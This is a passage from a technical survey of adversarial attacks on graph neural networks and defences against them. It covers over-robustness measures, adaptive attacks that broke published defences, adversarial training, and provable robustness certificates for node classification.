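| As many as the node had, plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At distance 1, the features alone give 68.4% accuracy, and the Bayes classifier reaches 91.7% by also using the links. Adding four links changes the right answer for two thirds of the nodes. At distance 5, the features alone give 99.3% accuracy, so the links hardly matter.

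These budgets are not unusually large. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues compares attacks at one to five changes per target. A budget for the whole graph can be even looser, because an attacker can use much of it on one node.

The figures show that the budget allows changes that alter the right answer, but an attack may cause a misclassification before making them. Nettack, however, uses its whole budget. When Gosch and colleagues ran it with the original budget, the node's number of links plus two, it changed the right answer for 90.1% of nodes at distance 1. In the 2018 experiments, Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML targets to 1% with the same budget. Some of those apparent errors may have been reasonable, because the node's neighbourhood had changed so much, but Cora-ML has no reference classifier to show how many.

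This is also a reason to limit changes both per node and in total during robust training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* sums up the finding as a warning against changing more links at a node than it has.

### Over-robust models

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues counted how many link changes a model withstood and how many of those came before the right answer changed. They divided both counts by the node's number of links and averaged the results over nodes. The over-robust share is the fraction of measured robustness that comes after the right answer changes. If a model withstood five added links on the node in the worked example, only two would count as genuine robustness, and the over-robust share would be 60%.

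The next table gives this share as a percentage at distance 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's number of links. The weak attack links each target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own.

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| GAT | 29.2 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| GAT with label propagation | 20.5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
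| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 5.4 | – |
| Network that ignores links | 35.6 | 26.4 | – |

Every GNN tested was over-robust. The network in the last row never changes its answer when the links change, so it would score as perfectly robust on ordinary tests. Under the weak attack, the GCN's over-robust share was not far below that network's.

A strong attack usually fools a GNN before the right answer changes, which leaves less room for over-robustness. The choice of attack therefore affects which model looks best. Under a version of DICE that only adds links, label propagation seemed to be by far the least robust method. When only changes that preserved the right answer were counted, it was the most robust at distances of 0.5 and below. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, this correction changed the rankings little.

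Label propagation helps because it uses the known labels of a node's neighbours, which reach the GNNs only indirectly through features. In the combined model, the GNN first predicts the class probabilities of the unlabelled nodes. Label propagation then repeatedly spreads the known labels and these predictions along the links, mixing part of each starting value back in at every step. Adding label propagation removed about a third of the GCN's over-robustness under the weak attack and most of it under GR-BCD.

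The effect of label propagation on the GCN's accuracy depended on the features. It raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1% at distance 0.5, but lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7% at distance 5. Nearly all the other nodes had known labels in these experiments, which suits label propagation unusually well.

Applying Nettack's degree test barely changed the over-robust share. Gosch and colleagues tried it on another kind of synthetic graph, in which nodes with many links attract more, because the block model does not produce the power law the test assumes.

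### Robustness without a loss of accuracy

Work on image classifiers has suggested that robustness comes at the cost of accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved that this need not be so if robustness takes account of changes in the right answer. Their theorem concerns one new node joining a fully labelled graph, and a model $f$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda\big[\lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f, g) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{over}(f, g)\big].$$

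The first term is the expected error on the new node. The other two are the probabilities that the allowed changes include an adversarial example and an over-robust example. The weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are zero or positive. By the theorem, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, so no choice of weights reduces accuracy.

The result requires that the reference $g$ be a Bayes classifier, that the models under consideration include a Bayes classifier, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Under these conditions, a Bayes classifier agrees with $g$, so both of its robustness terms are zero, the lowest possible value. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher expected error, which its robustness terms cannot offset.

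The theorem does not show that a GNN can represent the Bayes classifier or that training would find it. Robustness is also not enough without accuracy. A model that always predicts the opposite of the Bayes classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require the model to be right on the original graph.

### Graphs with no known right answer

The main objection is that the Bayes classifier is not known for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for indirect signs on citation networks. They linked test papers in Cora-ML to similar papers from a single other class and counted the links needed to change a GCN's answer. For papers with one original link, the median was more than ten. One citation probably should not outweigh ten, but a test paper's words might justify the original answer, so this result is only suggestive. Adding label propagation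 made the answers easier to change and left accuracy almost the same, at 86.7% compared with 87.1% without it.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Jo and colleagues object that the method works only on synthetic graphs and is hard to extend to real ones, but their own measure does not address the correct label. *AHSG* (2024) presents an attack meant to preserve a node's main meaning. It uses the Bayes classifier to check this, so it also has to run the check on block-model graphs. The correct answer is available for some other tasks, such as counting the separate pieces of a graph, as Dai and colleagues did, or solving certain optimisation problems.

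The block model also leaves out what a label means in practice. It assigns a node's class first and its links afterwards, and the Bayes classifier treats the attacker's links as if the same process produced them. The added links change the evidence about the node, but not its assigned class. If someone hijacks an honest account and uses it to contact spammers, the new links reflect what the account now does, and a model should change its answer. But a fraudster who fakes links to honest customers is still a fraudster, so a model would be right to keep flagging the account, even if the Bayes classifier's answer changes and this measure counts the model as over-robust.

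## Defended graph models under adaptive attacks

A defence can do well in a test because it makes the model robust, or because the attack wasn't designed to counter it. The pruning models in Chen and colleagues' experiments resisted fake nodes only until the attacker made those nodes resemble their neighbours. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) built adaptive attacks against seven well-known defences, most of which did little or no better than an undefended GCN.

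In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine image defences they studied. Papers on robust GNNs nevertheless continued to rely on attacks computed for a plain GCN, usually with Nettack or Metattack.

### How the seven defences work

Attacks tend to link papers with dissimilar texts, so before training, Jaccard-GCN removes every link between papers whose Jaccard similarity is at or below a threshold. This similarity is the number of words two papers share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If one paper contains 20 words, the other contains 30 and they share 5, the similarity is 5/45, or about 0.11.

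GNNGuard applies a similar filter inside the network. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes. Links with a similarity below 0.1 get no weight, and the rest get more weight the more similar their nodes are. GNNGuard also blends each layer's link weights with those from the previous layer.

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation that keeps only its broad patterns. A symmetric matrix is a sum of simple pieces, one for each eigenvector $v_k$ and eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and the approximation keeps the $r$ pieces with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms:

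$$A = \sum_{k} \lambda_k v_k v_k^{\top} \;\approx\; \sum_{k \le r} \lambda_k v_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Its designers had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affected the small pieces, which this low-rank step discards.

ProGNN learns a cleaner graph $S$ together with the weights of a GCN. It starts from $S = A$ and alternates between training the GCN and adjusting $S$, which lowers the training loss plus four penalties:

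$$\beta_1\|S-A\|_F^2 + \frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2 + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1.$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the original graph, and the second penalizes links between dissimilar nodes. The third is the sum of the singular values of $S$, which favours a low-rank graph, and the fourth favours a graph with few links. The numbers $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ set the strength of each penalty.

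RGCN represents each hidden feature as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single number. Each layer multiplies a feature by $e^{-\gamma v}$, where $v$ is its variance, so uncertain features count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 2 keeps 14%.

GRAND changes the training. It erases all the features of randomly chosen nodes, then averages what is left over neighbourhoods of increasing size:

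$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat{A}^k\hat{X}.$$

Here $\hat{X}$ holds the features after erasure. An ordinary neural network classifies each node from its row of $\bar{X}$. GRAND trains on several randomly erased copies at once and penalises the network when its predictions differ between them, which should stop it depending on any one neighbour.

Soft-Median-GDC, which Geisler and colleagues developed, replaces the average over neighbours. It first recomputes the link weights from random walks that often return to their starting node, and keeps the 64 strongest per node. It then finds the median of each feature in the neighbourhood and multiplies the weight of neighbour $j$ by a factor proportional to

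$$\exp\left(-\frac{c_j}{T\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $c_j$ is the neighbour's distance from the median, $d$ is the number of features and $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The soft median limits the effect of one extreme neighbour, but not of several ordinary ones. In the earlier averaging example, one neighbour at −3 was enough to flip a node with a score of +0.2 and two neighbours at +1. The median of these four scores is 0.6. With equal starting weights and $T = 0.5$, the outlier gets almost no weight and the soft median is 0.73, far from flipping. But replacing the outlier with three neighbours at −1 still flips the node. The median falls to −0.4 and the soft median to −0.54, both lower than the plain average of −0.13.

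### How the study tested them

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture, and then into finer groups. They took one defence from most groups, usually the most cited one with public code. They took both Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN from one group because the two rely on different principles. They left out adversarial training and a small miscellaneous group. They chose the defences before running any experiments and reported results for all of them, so the poor results do not come from picking weak examples.

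The tests used a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, and Citeseer, with 2,110 papers and 3,668 links. Whole-graph attacks could change up to 15% of the links. For attacks on single nodes, the experimenters drew 120 targets per data split, each with 1 to 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had links. They tested each defence against evasion and poisoning.

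Many defences did badly with their published settings, so the experimenters retuned them to resist the adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They retuned the plain GCN in the same way. The comparison probably still makes the defences look more robust than they are. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, so its measured robustness is likely to be more accurate than that of a defence that had faced only one serious attempt to break it.

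Their recipe for an adaptive attack has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates and which part of the model it changes.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses, for example by reusing changes computed for a similar model or by trying every single link flip near a target.
3. Attack through the gradient of the defended model, first with a quick method and then with PGD. For poisoning, use meta-gradients, as in Metattack or Meta-PGD.
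4. Replace or remove any component that blocks the gradient or makes it unstable. Restore the complete defence before measuring the damage.
5. Choose a loss that tracks success, such as the tanh margin, instead of cross-entropy.
6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as its step size.

The fourth step took different forms for different defences:

| Defence | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|
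| Jaccard-GCN | Skipped links that the filter would remove |
| GNNGuard | Kept a gradient for links below the similarity threshold |
| SVD-GCN | Replaced the low-rank step with fixed weights |
| ProGNN | Dropped the low-rank penalty and attacked several models with different random starting weights |
| RGCN | Enlarged a small constant to keep poisoning calculations stable |
| GRAND | Used one erased copy per training step and repeated the same random choices in every round |
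| Soft-Median-GDC | Computed distances from the median for all nodes, so that absent links also had a gradient |

A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Attacking ProGNN required combining several tricks, including starting the search from perturbations that had worked on a plain GCN.

### Breaking SVD-GCN

Standard attacks fail against SVD-GCN. Nettack uses its perturbation budget on links that the model's low-rank approximation then removes. Gradient attacks do badly because a small change to the graph can shift the eigenvectors sharply, which makes the gradient through them unstable.

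The attackers avoided this by computing the leading eigenvectors once, on the clean graph, and estimating how well a new link would survive. They formed the matrix

$$P = \sum_{k \le r} v_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii} + P_{jj}).$$

The entry $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when node $i$ features strongly in the leading eigenvectors. If $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LRA}$ stands for the low-rank approximation, then roughly

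$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Both $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$ and $W$ are now constants, so the attacker can take ordinary gradient steps on $\delta A$.

Suppose a graph consists of a hub with four neighbours, plus a separate pair of linked nodes, and SVD-GCN keeps two eigenvectors. Both describe the hub and its neighbours. $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each neighbour and 0 for each node in the pair. A new link to one of the pair has an estimated weight of 0.5 if it comes from the hub and 0.125 if it comes from one of the hub's neighbours. Recomputing the approximation with the link added gives 1.17 for the hub's link and 0.50 for the neighbour's. The estimates are too low because a single link shifts the eigenvectors of such a small graph, but they correctly show that the hub's link survives better.

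As this example suggests, the adaptive attacks on Cora-ML mostly connected papers that already had many links. By changing at most 5% of the links, they cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one whole-graph setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among seven classes would give about 14%. SVD-GCN's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, which did far less damage even though it could make fractional changes throughout the matrix.

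### How much robustness was left

A defence may look good at one budget and poor at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached at each budget $b$ and measured the area under the resulting curve $c(b)$. For attacks on single nodes they used the whole area, because nearly every target failed within the maximum budget.

Accuracy under a whole-graph attack keeps falling as the budget grows, so the area would depend on an arbitrary choice of maximum. They stopped the curve where it meets $a_{MLP}$, the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the links:

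$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{MLP}\big)\,db, \qquad c(b) \ge a_{MLP} \text{ for } b \le b_0.$$

Beyond $b_0$, the model's owner would do better to ignore the graph. The measure also penalises a defence that gains robustness by losing a lot of accuracy on the clean graph. On its scale, 0% matches the network that ignores links and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Switching from attacks computed on a plain GCN to adaptive ones lowered these areas by 40% on average, which is not the same as a loss of 40 percentage points of accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The GCN attacks were already stronger than those in most papers, because the experimenters transferred whichever attack had worked best on the GCN at each whole-graph budget.

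Almost half the defences did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC still beat the GCN in some settings, but by less than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but was weaker on Cora-ML, so a defence could look worthwhile on one dataset and not on another. Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness does not fully explain the weak results.

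The successful attacks differed between defences. Against GNNGuard, attackers added links between nodes with very similar features and relied more on deletions, which a filter cannot undo. Against Jaccard-GCN, they only had to link papers that shared some words. The links they changed joined papers of the same class about as often as in attacks on the plain GCN, so the filter was poor at catching links between classes.

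*GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general explanation for such failures. Most defences rely on one property to distinguish an attacker's links from genuine ones. An attacker who knows the property can search for links that pass this test, so the defence stops only the attacks that don't take it into account.

The study has several limits. Both graphs are small citation networks, because most of the defences could not handle larger ones. In one test on the much larger arXiv graph, with a single training run, a filter based on cosine similarity gave some protection against transferred changes but did slightly worse than a plain GCN under an adaptive attack. The attacks changed only links, not features, and the study did not check whether they also changed a node's correct label. This will sometimes have happened, since the budgets allowed changes of up to twice a node's number of links. It affects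 the GCN as well as the defences, so it probably matters more for the absolute figures than for the comparison between them.

### A test set of attacked graphs

Adaptive attacks take work to design, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the perturbed graphs from their experiments as a quick first test for new defences. They had tried each attack on every other model and found that some transferred well, especially those computed against ProGNN. A new defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case.

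Passing the test proves much less, because the collection contains no graphs designed to attack a new defence. In 15 of 16 comparisons of whole-graph attacks on Cora-ML, the attack built for a particular model damaged it most. SVD-GCN, the weakest defence in the study, would have passed part of the test if the collection had left out the graphs made for it.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

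Real attackers will rarely know the model's weights, its training data and every detail of its defence. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues assumes they do not know the defence, and its results are much more favourable to defences. With one link changed per target, GNNGuard misclassified an average of 5.0% of targets under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning, across seven attacks and three homophilous graphs. On Cora, PR-BCD caused a plain GCN to misclassify 32.1% of targets and GNNGuard to misclassify 8.1%. GRAND was the second-best defence.

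These figures measure resistance to attacks computed for another model, and the benchmark excludes attacks designed to bypass a defence's main mechanism. A simple baseline, which picks new neighbours by their features and number of links without using gradients, was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models. On undefended models for the same kind of graph, it was the weakest of the seven attacks on average. The more elaborate attacks evidently lost much of their advantage when used on a model other than the one they were computed on.

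GNNGuard's results on Chameleon, a graph where linked nodes usually differ in class, show another way a score can mislead. The filter deleted every link, and no attack fooled the model on any target. Ignoring the graph in this way would not raise a model's score on the area measure.

A secret defence may therefore give some protection against an attacker with a small budget. This protection may be unreliable, because perturbations transferred from ProGNN damaged other defended models without using any knowledge of how those models worked.

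### Defences from late 2025 and 2026

Newer defences use more elaborate filters and architectures, but their designers have not always tested them with adaptive attacks. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) removes links that fit poorly with what a trained GNN has learned. The method builds a new graph by joining each node to the nodes with the most similar learned representations. It compares this graph with the original and gives high scores to links between nodes whose representations are far apart. It then deletes the 20% of links with the highest scores.

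On Citeseer, pruning lowered a GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2% before any attack. The attack added up to 678 links between test papers and similar-looking papers from other classes, which lowered the unpruned model's accuracy to 66.2%, while the pruned model scored 66.3%. Pruning therefore reduced accuracy as much as the attack it was meant to stop. With an attack budget of 10%, the pruned model was still less accurate than the unpruned one, at 65.9% compared with 67.0%.

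Wang computed the attack links on the original graph, without adapting them to the pruning, and added the same links to both versions of the graph after the pruning. Because the filter was never applied to these links, the experiment measures how sensitive the two trained models are, not whether the score can identify an attacker's links.

Disentangled learning is instead meant to limit a misleading neighbour's effect to some of a node's features. *GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) projects each node's features into three separate spaces and compares neighbours within each one. A neighbour whose similarity is far from the typical value for that neighbourhood gets no weight in the first mixing steps. The model also places a sphere around each class and can leave a node unclassified if it falls outside all of them.

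After the Min-Max attack changed 25% of Cora's links, GJDNet had 77.7% accuracy and a plain GCN had 73.9%. Part of this gap already existed on the clean graph, where GJDNet scored 85.6% and the GCN 83.3%. On PubMed with the same budget, GJDNet reached 68.0%, well below the 77.1% of SimPGCN, an older defence that adds links between similar nodes. Cui and colleagues tested Min-Max, Nettack and random changes, but report no attack built against their model. An attacker who knew GJDNet's filter could look for neighbours of typical similarity that still push the prediction towards the wrong class.

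Graph classification has a further weak point, the pooling step that combines all the nodes into one vector. In *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025) replace the usual sum, average or maximum with RS-Pool, which uses the dominant singular vector of the node representations. This is the main direction in which the representations point, and a change to a few nodes should barely turn it if the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is well above the second, $\sigma_2$. Their bound on the expected change in the output is proportional to

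$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the change to the node features. The bound concerns the average change within the budget, so it does not guarantee anything about the worst one.

RS-Pool did best under the gradient attack on all eight datasets, with up to 30% of the links changed. On D&D, a set of protein graphs, its accuracy fell from 74.6% before the attack to 30.4%, compared with 16.6% for the next-best method under attack. The main experiments used general gradient, genetic and random attacks, none of which targeted the gap between the two singular values. An attacker who first shrank that gap might rotate the dominant vector much more easily.

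Ma and colleagues' tests of language-model-assisted GNNs have the same weakness, because they used transferred attacks.

RGDM, by contrast, was tested against attacks designed for it. It learns from the attacked graph to generate extra labelled nodes and links, then trains an existing robust classifier, SG-GSR, on the enlarged graph. While learning, the generator selects which links to trust and favours simple, low-rank patterns in its internal features. The attacker's links stay in the final graph, although on Citeseer, adding 785 generated links reduces the attacker's changes from 25% to about 20.6% of the total.

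In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two adaptive versions of Metattack. One attacked the final enlarged graph, and the other also took gradients through the step that selects trusted links. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy RGDM added to SG-GSR under each attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the enlarged graph | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
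| Through the link selection | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The defence kept its advantage under both attacks, which is better evidence than there is for the other recent defences. But the advantage shrank on every dataset when the attacker used more knowledge of the defence, and the second experiment has no error bars. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the defence protects against arbitrary white-box attacks. Both tests used forms of Metattack, so a stronger search such as Meta-PGD could reduce the advantage further.

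## Adversarial training and provable guarantees for graph models

Most of the broken defences tried to filter out an attacker's links or limit their influence. Adversarial training instead exposes the model to attacked graphs while it learns. For a training graph $G$ with $m$ labelled nodes, it looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, y_i\big).$$

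Here $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains every graph the attacker could produce within the budget, and $\ell$ is the loss on node $i$ with label $y_i$. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real GNN, so training alternates between attacking the current model and taking a training step on the attacked graph.

### Why early attempts achieved little

Earlier work on GNNs reported modest gains from adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* traces most of these gains to self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model has already trained on the clean-graph predictions that it is supposed to keep under attack. In the paper's experiments with a GCN on Cora, self-training alone gave most of the robustness,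 while adversarial training alone could even make the model less robust.

In the transductive setting, a model that stores the clean graph is a perfect solution, and ordinary training can find something close to it. After adversarial training in this setting, GPRGNN, a more flexible model than the GCN, kept almost the same accuracy under severe attacks. It had memorised which features went with which predicted label, so it no longer needed the links.

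The paper therefore left the validation and test nodes out of the training graph and added them only for evaluation. This inductive setup makes memorisation useless, but the models were still too rigid and the attacker in training was still too powerful.

### Learnable message passing and per-node limits

A GCN mixes neighbours by a fixed formula, so training cannot do much about neighbours that have become unreliable. GPRGNN learns the formula:

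$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right).$$

An ordinary neural network computes $H$ from each node's own features. The learned weight $\gamma_k$ applies to information propagated $k$ steps along the links, with $K = 10$ in the experiments. If only $\gamma_0$ is above zero, the model does not use the graph.

That is nearly what GPRGNN learned on a small social network when the attacker was limited only by a budget for the whole graph. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so such an attacker can replace entire neighbourhoods, which may also change the papers' correct labels.

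The paper's attack, LR-BCD, adds a per-node limit to PR-BCD. After each gradient step, it goes through the candidate changes from largest to smallest and accepts each one only if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both end nodes. Suppose the total budget is two and node $a$ may have one change. If the candidates are $a$–$b$ at 0.9, $a$–$c$ at 0.8 and $d$–$e$ at 0.5, the attack accepts the first and third.

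The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in per cent. The attacks could change a number of links equal to 25% of the test nodes' total, and adversarial training used a 20% budget. LR-BCD could change at most half of each node's links.

| Model | Trained against | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GPRGNN | – | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | – | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
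| GCN | LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN | LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN | PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training helped GPRGNN much more than the GCN, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Each version of GPRGNN did best against the attack it had trained on, so the choice of training budget matters. The gains also varied between datasets. On WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, training against PR-BCD only raised GPRGNN's accuracy under that attack from 50.0% to 54.1%.

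The attacks used gradients from the defended models, but the training and test attacks belong to the same family, so a different search might do more damage. The per-node limit also rounds down, so LR-BCD cannot perturb a node with a single link, although a real attacker could.

Adversarial training seems to help other flexible models too. Foth and colleagues used their smooth versions of graph transformers for adversarial training and found that this could make the transformers considerably more robust than ordinary GNNs.

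### What a certificate proves

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a proof that there was nothing to find. For node $v$ it establishes that

$$f(G')_v = f(G)_v \quad \text{for every } G' \in \mathcal{B}(G).$$

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Most certificates are conservative, so a node without one may still be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified.

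The proof covers only the changes in $\mathcal{B}(G)$, so a certificate for changed words does not protect against added links. The proof also does not show that the right answer stays the same under those changes, so a certified prediction can be over-robust.

### Convex relaxation for feature changes

The first certificates for GNNs came from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their method needs the weights of a trained GCN, the graph and features that are all 0 or 1. The attacker may change up to $q$ features at each node near the target and $Q$ in total, but no links. For each rival class $y$, the method looks for the smallest possible lead of the current class $y^*$:

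$$m(y) = \min_{X'} \Big( f_\theta(A, X')_{v,y^*} - f_\theta(A, X')_{v,y} \Big).$$

If this is positive for every rival class, no allowed change can flip the prediction.

The exact minimum is hard to compute, partly because of the ReLU steps. The method first works out a lower limit $R$ and an upper limit $S$ for the input to each ReLU. If $R$ is negative and $S$ positive, it lets the output $h$ for an input $x$ take any value in the range

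$$\max(0, x) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{S\,(x - R)}{S - R}.$$

With $R = -1$ and $S = 3$, an input of 0 may give any output from 0 to 0.75, although the true output is 0. This extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so a positive minimum still proves robustness. The method also allows fractional features, but Zügner and Günnemann proved that this does not loosen the bound, because the relaxed problem always has an optimal solution with whole-number features.

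The remaining problem is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any valid solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A single unoptimised guess at a dual solution can therefore be enough for a certificate, and it takes about as much computation as running the GCN on the target's neighbourhood once per class. Optimising the guess raised the average certified budget on Cora-ML by only about half a feature.

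The dual also provides a candidate set of harmful changes, which the method tests on the real GCN. If these changes flip the prediction, the node is provably not robust. The method left at most 30% of nodes undecided at any budget.

Robust training uses the same lower bound. It adds a penalty whenever a node's guaranteed lead falls below a chosen margin. It also applies this penalty to unlabelled nodes, using a smaller margin. The table shows results with $Q = 12$ and $q$ set to 1% of the number of features.

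| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes certified, ordinary training | 54% | 17% | 15% |
| Nodes certified, robust training | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | 83% | 67% | 86% |
| Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust | 83% | 68% | 86% |

All of these nodes were in the graph during training, so the certified shares might be lower for new ones.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) notes that this relaxation is always at least as strong as interval bound propagation, a simpler method that passes a range of values through each layer. It also extends the certificate to attackers who find it harder or easier to add a feature than to delete one.

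### Randomised smoothing for sparse graphs

Randomised smoothing works with any GNN, because it uses only the model's predictions. It makes many random changes to the graph, classifies each noisy version, and returns the class with the most votes. If the winning margin is large enough, the result of the vote is guaranteed to stay the same after a few deliberate changes to the graph, although the original model's own prediction may still change.

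Earlier methods for discrete data flipped every entry with the same probability. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, showed why this fails on graphs. Each paper in Cora-ML has 2,809 possible partners and about six actual links. If every entry flips with a probability of 1%, a paper gains about 28 false neighbours and loses almost none of its real ones. The false links far outnumber the real ones, yet the noise removes too few real links to hide many deletions by an attacker.

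They therefore used separate probabilities for deleting a link ($p_-$) and adding one ($p_+$). When certifying links and features together, they set $p_- = 0.4$ and $p_+ = 0.00002$, so the average Cora-ML paper keeps between three and four real neighbours and gains about 0.06 false ones.

The simplest case to work through has $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_+ = 0$. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 99% of the noisy versions of the clean graph.

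If the attacker adds three links, the noise deletes all three with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. When it does, the result is a noisy version of the clean graph, so the right class gets at least $0.99 \times 0.512 \approx 0.507$ of the votes and still wins. With four added links, the noise deletes them all only 41% of the time, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Deletions are easier to certify. If the attacker deletes $r$ links, the noisy graphs are those the clean graph would have produced when the noise deleted the same $r$ links. The noise does this with probability $0.8^r$. In the worst case, all of the 1% of wrong votes fall within this group and make up $0.01/0.8^r$ of it. This share stays below half up to $r = 17$.

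So the same noise certifies 17 deletions but only three additions. The defender could certify more additions by raising $p_+$, but even a value of 1% adds dozens of false neighbours. On a sparse graph, the defender can therefore use much more deletion noise than addition noise.

Deletion certificates can still help against added links. If an attacker produced the observed graph by adding up to $r$ links, the unseen clean graph is at most $r$ deletions away. A certificate for $r$ deletions from the observed graph then proves that the smoothed model would give the same answer on both graphs.

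Bojchevski and colleagues counted additions and deletions across the whole graph, so the attacker could make all of them at one node. After the votes are collected, the computation needed for a certificate does not depend on the size of the graph. Certifying every test node in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent collecting votes, and each certificate held with 99% confidence.

On Cora-ML, using a single flip probability of 0.1 certified an average of about two feature changes per node. Using separate probabilities, $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.8$, raised the average to 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions. Links were harder to certify than features, and added links were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in links.

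### Certificates against poisoning

A certificate against poisoning has to cover everything that training might do with the corrupted data. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, made this manageable with the neural tangent kernel. For nodes $i$ and $j$, the kernel is

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j \rangle\big].$$

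It is large when a change in the weights that raises one node's score also raises the other's. For an infinitely wide network with a suitable loss, training gives the same result as a support vector machine with this kernel. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to labelled node $i$ and $C$ is a fixed cap. A set of equations and inequalities describes the best $\alpha$ exactly. The certificate puts these conditions in place of the training run, which turns two nested problems into one.

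The method needs the graph, the labels, the architecture, a list of nodes the attacker might control and a limit on how much each node's features can change. It bounds every kernel entry over all allowed features, then solves a mixed-integer linear program for each test node. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same after retraining on any allowed version of the data. This guarantee is certain for an infinitely wide network and holds with high probability for a sufficiently wide one.

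The computation required grows with the number of labelled nodes, $m$. The program has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ can only be 0 or 1. The main tests on a two-class version of Cora-ML used 20 labelled nodes, which gives 541 variables. The usual 140 labels on Cora would give more than 20,000.

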